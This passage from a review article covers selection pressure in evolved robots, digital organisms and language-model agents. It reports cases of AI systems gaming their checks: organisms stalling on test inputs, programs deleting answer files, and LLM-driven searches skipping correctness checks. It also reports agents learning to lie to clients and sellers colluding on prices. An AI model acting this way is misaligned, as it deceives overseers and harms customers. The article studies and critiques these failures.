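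A team could also score well by feeding a member that collected nothing, because agents can give food away. The score depends only on the smallest holding, so a team whose members hold 5, 20, 20 and 20 units scores the same as one whose members all hold 5. Neither problem reduced the total in this experiment, but both could matter in teams whose members have different abilities or jobs. The researchers leave open how the method would work in mixed teams, especially ones with selfish members, and suggest trying it with groups of language-model agents.

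Changing how a team is scored also doesn't make its behaviour carry over to new conditions. Floreano and Keller warn that evolved robots may exploit peculiarities of their test environment and then do much worse elsewhere. They recommend scoring robots in several environments and adding random variation to simulations. Robots can also lose abilities they seldom need. In one experiment, robots that evolved to hunt other robots became so good at catching their prey that they rarely reached a wall, and they stopped detecting and avoiding walls. When the prey later changed tactics, the hunters had to change too, and neither side settled on a stable strategy.

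## What unintended strategies have evolved in digital organisms?

In the robot experiments, a researcher's program scored the robots and copied the winners. In Avida, a widely used system for studying evolution, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created it in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Each program runs on its own simulated processor and copies itself one instruction at a time, with occasional errors. The copy overwrites a neighbouring program, so programs that copy themselves faster take over more of the space. Researchers can give extra processor time to programs that perform a task, such as adding two numbers. A program with twice the processor time runs twice as fast and usually leaves more copies.

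### The organisms that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Ofria tried to stop organisms in Avida from evolving to replicate faster. He was studying how organisms become robust to harmful mutations and wanted to exclude the effects of helpful ones. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, but then began to rise.

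Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers and replicated faster than their ancestors everywhere else. He told Discover (2005) that they were playing dead. Some fast mutants happened to stall on those particular numbers, and the system deleted the fast mutants that did not. The result does not require the "understanding of the test" that *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, attributes to the organisms.

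Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. A developer who tests each new AI agent only once, before deployment, is relying on the same kind of test that these organisms could pass by chance.

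### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose experiments went as planned had no reason to write in, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often it does.

The researcher Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. When he watched these creatures, he saw long poles with heavy heads. Each kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

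GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, evolves new versions of a program and favours those that pass the most tests. Researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but when the researchers read the code, they found that the programs were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring code gave every program full marks.

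### Flaws in the simulator

In other cases the score was reasonable, but the simulator calculated it wrongly. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, scoring it higher for putting less stress on the plane and pilot. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He became suspicious and found that these solutions braked with enormous force. The force was too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

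William Punch and a group of physicists looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model to calculate the energy. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but they ended the collaboration after the next results violated another physical law.

Dharna and colleagues draw a similar distinction between flawed scores and flawed environments but note that the boundary is fuzzy. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the strategy would still score well in a perfect simulation. Krcah's falling poles would, so the score was at fault. With Feldt's brakes, the environment was at fault, because a perfect simulation would have recorded the damage and the strategy would not have scored well.

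### When individual and group interests conflict

A third kind of unwanted behaviour can evolve even if the score and the simulator are both sound. Tierra, an artificial life system that Tom Ray built in 1990, had no set score for programs to exploit, but some programs lost their own copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites were shorter, so they could replicate with less computation.

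Goldsby and colleagues studied this kind of conflict in their 2014 Avida experiment, which used 400 groups of up to 25 organisms. Each organism could be rewarded for only one of five logic tasks. Two tasks doubled an organism's speed, two tripled it, and the hardest quadrupled it. Within a group, organisms doing tasks with larger rewards therefore tended to replace the others, much as cannibalism could help a beetle at its colony's expense. Every 100 time units, the researchers held 400 tournaments, each among five randomly chosen groups, and copied the group in each that performed the widest range of tasks.

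The experiment compared four treatments, with 30 populations in each. Picking tournament winners at random removed selection between groups, and giving the same reward for every task removed the conflict within groups.

| How groups won tournaments | Rewards to individuals | Average number of different tasks per group |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Equal | 0.89 |
| At random | Unequal | 0.77 |
| Widest range of tasks | Equal | 4.46 |
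| Widest range of tasks | Unequal | 4.51 |

Group selection produced a division of labour whether or not the rewards were equal. But this conflict was mild, because every task that helped the group also sped up the organism that performed it. In a harsher version, performing any task slowed an organism to between a quarter and three quarters of its normal speed, so idle organisms had the advantage. The average fell to 3.66 tasks, so group selection still worked but no longer fully offset the individual disadvantage.

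Movement between groups lowered the average number of tasks more than holding tournaments less often did. With the original rewards, the average fell from 4.51 tasks to 2.99 when 5% of offspring were born into a different group, and to 2.05 when 20% were. The average was 4.71 tasks with a tournament every 50 time units and 3.85 with one every 500.

In 18 of the 30 populations with unequal rewards and group selection, group members stayed genetically similar but did different tasks. In most of the others, groups contained distinct lineages that specialised in different tasks. The organisms could send one another messages, but disabling messaging in evolved groups lowered the average number of tasks only from 4.50 to 4.47. Disabling a memory that parents passed to their offspring lowered it to 3.2.

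The mixed groups survived because lineages with better-rewarded tasks used more processor time to make each copy, so all the lineages replicated at similar rates. Goldsby and colleagues call this reproductive restraint, which Wynne-Edwards had expected to find in wild animals. It evolved because a lineage that took over its group would have reduced the range of tasks, making the group less likely to be copied. Restraint also depended on continued group selection. After 10,000 time units without group selection, over 85% of the organisms had become less restrained.

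Under group selection, the organisms also evolved to time their tasks to the tournaments, and groups performed fewer tasks when the researchers moved them to a longer or shorter tournament schedule. If a developer always scores teams of agents at the same point in a job, the agents could likewise evolve to cooperate mainly then.

Cooperation can last without group selection. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in Aevol, another artificial life system, in which organisms evolved to secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. The researchers then changed the conditions so that producing the substance reduced an organism's fitness more. Most populations quickly stopped secreting it, but a few continued every time the researchers repeated this stage. In those populations, the genes for secretion often overlapped with genes the organism needed for its metabolism, so a mutation that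 stopped secretion would usually have damaged metabolism too. Selection within the group preserved the metabolic genes, and cooperation persisted as a correlated trait.

### What group selection can and cannot fix

Group selection addresses only one of these three causes, the conflict between individual and group, because a team can exploit a flawed score or simulator as easily as an individual can.

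Group selection can even spread an exploit that individual selection would not. The GenProg program that deleted the answer files gained no advantage over its peers, because they all received full marks. If there had been many groups of programs, each with its own answer files, the group with the file-deleting program would have beaten the others. An experimenter who copied the best group would then have copied that program too.

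Dharna and colleagues describe a team exploit from reinforcement learning. Researchers trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that regrew. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, instead of destroying the units. The agents were not competing with their teammates, so making them more cooperative would not have solved the problem.

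### Did the repairs hold?

Changing the score stopped the exploits in some cases. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. He then let each creature settle before measuring its speed, which stopped the falling. The GenProg researchers also eventually closed their loopholes by changing the score or forbidding certain actions. But Krcah's second score only replaced one exploit with another.

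Varying the tests has also worked in some cases but not others. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were edible and which were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks scored well by eating every second item and ignoring most of their sensory input. Putting the items in random order solved the problem. Ofria used random inputs too, but organisms could still pass his test by luck.

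Researchers usually discovered the exploits by watching the behaviour or reading the code, often because a score looked too good. Lehman and colleagues recommend regular inspection, though it only reveals exploits and doesn't fix them.

Recent evolutionary searches that use language models to write and modify programs have produced similar exploits. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its system could write code for graphics processors that ran 10 to 100 times faster. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders could not confirm the gains. The company then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that let it skip the correctness check in a number of cases. Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of the code. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*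 describes a stricter benchmark that Sakana's researchers later built to test programs under more varied conditions.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which made discoveries in mathematics, also found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed that answer to something easier to match. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that evolving code is probably more prone to such exploits than evolving more restricted objects, because code can interfere with the program that runs it.

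AlphaEvolve is a later Google system of the same kind. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of its users, reports that exploits are a frequent failure. In one user's experiment, the system redefined what the length of a list meant. AlphaEvolve's developers had collected common exploits and used a language model to check each experiment for them before it began. This caught many problems, but new exploits still commonly appeared during the search. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* also recommends blocking certain programming commands and testing the winning programs on data not used in the search.

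A single successful exploit can spread quickly because a program that uses it gets an inflated score and is repeatedly selected as a parent. Vesper, a system from *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), therefore has a separate agent read each program that passes evaluation, and bars those suspected of using exploits from becoming parents. This is safer than inspecting only the winner at the end of the search. But the agent becomes part of the selection process, as Ofria's test did, so any exploit it regularly misses can still spread.

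Something similar happened in Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored how unsafe each answer was. According to Dharna and colleagues, the search filled its collection with useless prompts that led this second model to label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers switched to a judge that compared answers with one another, which was harder to fool.

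Testing on a task not used for selection can show whether an improvement is real. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrote their own code and were selected by their benchmark scores. In one run, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The best agent from that run also solved 28.9% of tasks in another benchmark, Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The best agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%. The gains were therefore partly general, but both benchmarks measure only coding. The researchers warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, repeated selection could make the agents worse in that respect even as their scores rise.

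## Does cooperation survive when successful language-model agents are copied?

In a social dilemma, the top earner is often the agent that gives least, so copying high earners can remove cooperation even if no agent exploits a flaw in the score. Researchers have tested this by having populations of language-model agents play such games and copying the most successful. Cooperation usually survived when the same two agents met many times, but it mostly disappeared when dozens of anonymous agents shared one pot. Nearly all of these experiments used individual selection, though one from June 2026 compared it with group selection.

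### What the agents inherit

The agents in these experiments inherit a piece of text or a choice of which model to use, while the models' weights stay fixed. In an early example, *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023), each agent's "gene" was a written description of its personality. A language model turned this description into a strategy and rewrote it to produce mutations. The 50 GPT-4o agents in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* inherited strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi.

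Inheritance can also be less direct than copying. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated agents that harvest a shared resource. Their simple rule-based agents copied the settings of higher earners, while their language-model agents only read about how some of their peers had done and decided what to change. What passes from one language-model agent to the next therefore depends on how the model interprets what it reads.

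Because the weights stay fixed, selection can only favour behaviours that a model already produces when prompted. If someone deletes the evolved prompt, the model behaves as it did before.

### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes published one of the first of these experiments in December 2024. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round the agents form random pairs, and one member of each pair, the donor, can give up any amount. The other receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles for 12 rounds and never meet the same partner twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor. The agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units if every donor gave everything it had, and with 10 if nobody gave anything.

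An agent can still gain by giving if others reward it for a good record. Vallinder and Hughes cite a standard result that a strategy of helping only those who have helped others can resist free riders if qb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is what the donor gives up, and q is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with q in place of relatedness. Since b is twice c in this game, q must be above one half.

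While free riders are rare, agents that give to everybody do just as well as agents that use this strategy, and once they are common, free riders can return. A stable norm must also excuse an agent for refusing to help a free rider, so donors need to know whom the recipient refused. Vallinder and Hughes therefore told each donor what the recipient had last given, what that earlier partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. When they cut this to one step, cooperation grew less.

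After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then modified those strategies to create their own. The researchers did five runs of ten generations with each of three models.

Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. One randomly chosen Claude strategy from the first generation opened by giving 40%, and one from the tenth opened by giving 62%. For GPT-4o, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

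Claude's agents also failed to build cooperation in two of their five runs. In those two runs, first-generation agents gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid collapse, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

### Was it selection or drift?

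Claude's agents may have become more generous because generous agents survived. In the best Claude run, selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But Claude's new agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Such a bias in how each model rewrites strategies would raise Claude's donations and lower GPT-4o's even if survivors were chosen at random.

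Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design doesn't rule this out. A neutral control would have helped, and five more Claude runs would have cost only about $51, at $10.21 each. Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral control to their market experiment for this reason.

Pilgrim and colleagues also note that strategic reasoning was central to the donor game. The agents knew the rules, including that the best-performing half would survive, and the researchers asked them to think through what would succeed. A new agent could therefore improve on the advice by reasoning about the game. The experiment shows that societies built on different models develop differently under the same procedure, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from selection.

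### Copying higher earners in larger groups

In 2026, Willis and colleagues studied a different situation, in which people choose AI assistants and switch when somebody else's assistant earns more. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for either "collective" or "selfish" strategies, using several synonyms for each word. The model described each strategy in plain English and then turned it into a Python program. The researchers collected 512 programs for every combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all.

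The programs played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

- The public goods game was the one described earlier.
- In the collective risk game, every player receives two units if at least half cooperate, and each defector also keeps one unit.
- In the common resource game, defectors harvest twice as much as cooperators from a stock that regrows. If everyone defects in one round, the stock is gone for good.

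Each simulation had 512 users, and each user had a model and an attitude. In every generation the users played at least four games in random groups. Each user then looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own)))

The two π terms are the users' earnings on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly earnings affect copying. With β at 1, a user copied an equally successful peer half the time and a peer who earned 0.1 more 52.5% of the time. This bias is slight, but the simulations ran for 2,000 generations. A user who switched received a random program written by the same model with the same attitude, rather than the peer's own program, so the new strategy could differ from the one that had succeeded.

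The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the players could earn and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

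Random mutations occasionally changed a user's model or attitude. They favoured neither attitude, so without selection about half the users would have been collective. In the first two games, the share was lower than that even in groups of four, so selection worked against collective users, though much less than in groups of 64.

The 91% in the common resource game was due more to users' choice of model than to their choice of attitude. Gemini ended up with 84% of the users, split almost evenly between its collective and selfish strategies. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies sustained the resource whatever the mix of attitudes, so users who copied higher earners settled on a model whose "selfish" strategies were fairly restrained. This restraint did not help in larger groups. With 64 players, even groups using only Gemini's collective strategies reached just 50% welfare.

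### Why small groups helped

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups helped because some of them consist, by chance, entirely of collective users. If half the population is collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64. A wholly cooperative group can earn far more than the others, which raises the average earnings of collective users.

Chance grouping alone is not enough for cooperation to survive, because a player still earns more in any single round of the public goods game by keeping its unit. The strategies must also respond to what the other players do.

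Suppose half the population contributes in the first round and continues only if all the other members contributed in the round before. The other half never contributes. These are the average earnings over 20 rounds in random groups:

| Strategy | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes while everyone else does | 22.6 | 20.0 |
| Never contributes | 20.8 | 21.0 |

In groups of four, a conditional contributor has a one in eight chance of meeting three others like itself, and all four then earn 40 units. Otherwise, it stops contributing after one round and loses little. In groups of 64, it contributes once, encounters free riders, and gains nothing from contributing conditionally.

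Many of the real strategies were less strict. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies generally kept contributing to the public good as long as a sizeable minority did, which let selfish users profit. Contributors also get back less in large groups, with only a thirty-second of each unit returned in a group of 64 instead of half. Group size therefore changed both the incentives and the chance of a fully cooperative group, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

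Willis and colleagues call the effect group selection, but unlike in Wade's and Muir's experiments, nobody scored or discarded whole groups. Individual users copied other individuals, and the groups broke up after every game. The benefit did not depend on a few users being lucky in their groups. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out such luck, welfare in groups of four was almost unchanged at 63%, 57% and 90%.

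Copying higher earners more strictly (a higher β) generally reduced the share of collective users. But it improved welfare in the common resource game with groups of four, because more users switched to Gemini.

### When the same two agents keep meeting

A May 2026 study by Zúñiga Bolívar seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tested four recent models in the prisoner's dilemma, using a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). In a round of this two-player game, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds.

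Zúñiga Bolívar asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under three styles of prompt, which gave 12 combinations of model and prompt. In each of 500 runs per combination, a population of 12 agents, four of each attitude, evolved by copying higher scorers until only one attitude remained. Without selection, each attitude would win a third of the time.

Cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations. Neutral strategies led by a narrow margin in the other two, and those neutral strategies cooperated with each other almost all the time. Aggressive strategies won between 2% and 27% of runs, always less than expected by chance.

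With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive and cooperative strategies each averaged 1.89 points a round when they played each other. The aggressive strategies could not exploit their partners for long because the partners stopped cooperating. Cooperative strategies had a large advantage when they met one another, averaging 2.98 points a round.

Both studies used GPT-5.4 Mini, with contrasting results. Its aggressive strategies won only 2% of runs in the prisoner's dilemma with a plain prompt. In Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, its selfish strategies took over 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. The instructions differed, but the same model can produce either outcome.

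The most likely explanation is that the games differ in how well they let agents reciprocate. In a pair, an agent that stops cooperating punishes only the partner that defected. In a public goods game with 64 players, an agent that stops contributing deprives every member of 1/32 of a unit, including those that cooperated. Players who see only the total contribution also cannot identify the free riders. The donor game falls between these cases because partners never meet again, but each agent carries a record of its past actions. The results of *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* also fit this explanation. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks, cooperation lasted through 100 generations in all three languages, though its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

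The two studies also differed in population size and in how agents copied one another, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether those differences matter.

Cooperation in pairs was less secure when actions were sometimes reversed. With a 10% chance of reversal for each action, aggressive strategies won more often than they did without reversals in all 12 combinations, and in three they won more often than either alternative. A reversed action can look like a betrayal and lead a cooperative partner to retaliate. When aggressive agents also started with eight of the 12 places, they won 65% of runs on average, about what their starting share would give them by chance.

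Aggressive strategies also did better under a style of prompt in which the model criticised and rewrote its own strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised their average score from 61% to 91% of the cooperative strategies' score, and their share of wins from 2% to 23%. Cooperation had done well partly because the model was bad at writing aggressive strategies.

### Group size and population size

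Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population favoured a fair contributor, whereas Willis and colleagues found that larger groups favoured selfish users. The findings are compatible because Huynh and colleagues increased the number of agents available for copying but kept each group at six players.

In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its fair share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When the pool was one round of fair shares short of the target before the last round, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time. With one Qwen agent among five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group missed its target in 19 of 30 games, whereas groups of Gemini alone never missed. At moderate and high risk, selection favoured Gemini instead once the population reached seven or eight.

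The winning behaviour was largely a fixed habit. Gemini contributed the same amount even when there was no risk and its contributions helped nobody. Selection favoured a model whose usual behaviour suited this game, but the same habit would be wasteful in another.

Results at two group sizes are also a poor guide to results at the sizes in between. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction among language models can strengthen an individual model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects do not change steadily with group size. Results for groups of 16 assistants, for example, may not fall halfway between those for groups of four and 64.

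### Selecting whole groups of language-model agents

The closest counterpart to the breeding experiments is *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, including Vallinder and Hughes, June 2026). According to Huynh and colleagues, prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while group selection kept them prosocial. The theory behind Muir's hen experiments predicts this result when group mates inherit different prompts. Keeping prompts prosocial is a weaker result than turning selfish prompts into cooperative ones, though it may be enough for a developer who starts with a cooperative model.

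The constitution experiment by Kumar and colleagues also selected by group score. However, all the agents in a society shared one set of rules, so the experiment did not test whether group selection can overcome an advantage for selfish agents within a group.

A developer who runs all the agents can select whole groups, but nobody can do so when hundreds of people each choose their own assistant, as in Willis and colleagues' simulation. For large groups like this, the researchers recommend reputation systems, ways for agents to communicate, or limits on what agents can do.

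## Do language-model agents selected on a proxy develop unintended behaviour?

In the cooperation games, the agents had the rules and could reason about how to win. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market were given only a sum to solve. They were not told what earned money or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no feedback, memory or contact with one another. Accuracy still rose when the market penalised wrong answers, but when it charged for the length of answers, the answers became short and nine out of ten were wrong.

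### Selection among agents that do not know the score

Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units for submitting any answer. Agents started with 1,000 units. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers brought no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Altered copies of profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. In the neutral control, two randomly chosen agents left each round instead. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

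The two markets were about equally harsh at first. The average agent lost 215 units a round in the accuracy market, at the starting accuracy of 37%, and 209 in the token market, at 309 tokens an answer. In either market, it would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
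| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The evolved prompts explain much of the difference. Those in the accuracy market contained instructions such as "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". Those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Claude multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out its working, so agents that followed the token-market prompts used few tokens but were usually wrong.

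The changes in the neutral control were not statistically significant, but they affect how much of the change in the other markets can be attributed to selection, as the shrinking controls did in Wade's experiment. Comparing the first and last rounds suggests that selection raised accuracy by 57 points in the accuracy market and lowered it by 27 in the token market. Comparing the final rounds with the neutral control instead gives a rise of 27 points and a fall of 57. The control is a fairer comparison for the token market, because about two agents left per round in both. In the accuracy market, fewer than one left per round on average, so the prompts were rewritten fewer times and had less opportunity to drift.

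Selection was also strongest in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral control. But the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so the prompts would probably have become even terser if the experiment had continued.

The formula for correlated response explains the direction of the change, because agents that wrote less were also less accurate. The correlation between length and accuracy was 0.78 in the neutral control and 0.82 across all conditions, so the payments did not create the link. Nobody has estimated the heritabilities needed to predict the size of the fall, but someone could do so by comparing parents with their offspring in the published prompts and records.

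The formula also predicts that selecting for accuracy will make answers longer. They got longer, but not significantly more than in the neutral control, so the experiment confirms the correlated response in only one of the two markets.

Like Wade's procedure, these markets selected among differences that already existed. But while eating the young helped to keep a beetle colony small, getting a sum wrong did not itself help an agent. Agents survived in the market by being brief, and inaccuracy was a side effect. The agents also had no way to harm one another, so the experiment cannot show whether they would gain at their group mates' expense, as a bullying hen does. Only the imaginary customer was worse off, and in the token market the customer could not penalise agents for mistakes.

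### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

People use "evolution" to describe several processes, including selection among agents, agents revising their own instructions after seeing how they did, and developers training a model's weights on whatever scored well. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, no agent was trying to save tokens, so a supervisor searching the agents' reasoning for a plan to cut corners would have found none. An agent that revises its own instructions is trying to score well and may write down how it plans to do so.

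In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges as little as $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs ten days but charges at least $6,500. An honest bidder would have to admit missing a requirement. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders write. After a bidding session, the agent learns the outcome, reflects on it and rewrites its instructions once. A second copy of GPT-4o, which knows the bidders' true abilities, counts the false claims.

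When given no instruction about honesty, all six models won more contracts after the rewrite and made false claims in more of their turns. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. False claims were already common before the rewrite. In the first version of the experiment, 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model, contained at least one.

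The direction of the change, which was the same in all six models, is better supported than its size. The "before" figures are identical to those for contests in which each bidder sent one message. In those contests the two bidders together won at most 12% of the time, whereas in longer debates one of them always won. If the "after" figures come from longer exchanges, the format explains part of the rise in wins. The measures of lying are also hard to reconcile. When a session contains only one message, the share of messages with a falsehood should equal the share of sessions with a falsehood, yet for GPT-5 the two figures are 64% and 94%.

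Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Testing this claim would require a population in which honest and deceptive agents compete to be copied, but their experiment had no copying and only one rewrite per agent.

They also tried guiding the rewrite towards honesty, using three models and ten scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest, but this may not show that honesty helps agents win, because about 40% of its turns still contained falsehoods. It made more than five false claims a session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. The agents' original instructions in this test allowed them to lie, so the result does not show how they would behave under a rule against lying.

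Most of this lying was deliberate. Gemini's reflections showed it choosing to deceive in 80% of turns when it had no guidance for or against deception. When the researchers asked agents to assess their own statements, the agents recognised every falsehood the auditor had found, but after guidance that encouraged deception, Gemini and Qwen missed about 30% of them. Reading an agent's notes could therefore expose such lying, but would work less well for agents that have learned to describe it as a legitimate tactic.

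Memory can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never rewrites its instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents can become less safe as they accumulate memories of past tasks, and can introduce security flaws when they create and reuse their own tools.

### When a better team harms its customers

A separate model can also do the rewriting. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) simulated markets with two GPT-5.2 sellers, which could see each other's past prices but could not send messages. The sellers shared a page of strategic advice. To increase their combined profit, another language model revised this advice three times after reading the records of four 30-period markets. Each revision replaced the previous version whether or not profits had improved, so no selection took place.

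Tian compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone, and the monopoly price, at which a single owner of both products would earn the most. The sellers charged more than the competitive price from the start, before they had any shared advice. Revising the advice did not significantly change their total profit, but it made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing. The advice came to include avoiding identical prices, keeping a stable discount relative to the other seller, and raising prices when the other seller did.

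At most, optimising the prompts made existing collusion more orderly, and the evidence for that is modest. The difference between the original and final rounds had a p-value of 0.0303, which would not be significant after a standard correction if Tian also compared the first two revisions with the start. The steadier pricing did carry over to four markets that the rewriting model had not seen.

Tian's result matters for cooperative AI because the sellers shared the same advice and were scored on their group's total profit, both of which the breeding experiments support. But sellers who cooperate well charge customers higher prices, and the score did not count customers' losses. Changing the score from individual profit to group profit can therefore make this kind of behaviour more likely.

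### Training a model on what audiences prefer

A change to a model's weights is harder to inspect than a prompt. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

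The table gives the results for the second version. A model that was only as persuasive as before training would win 50% of comparisons with the untrained model. False claims are misrepresentations of a product in one task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
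| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information did not mention the material. The simulated customers couldn't check such details, so an invented detail could help a pitch as much as a real one. But Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so competing for an audience does not always make a model less truthful.

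Some of the paper's best-known figures make the pattern look stronger than it is. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from versions of Llama trained in different ways. In the version with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, which shows that it had become more persuasive to humans but not that it had become more deceptive.

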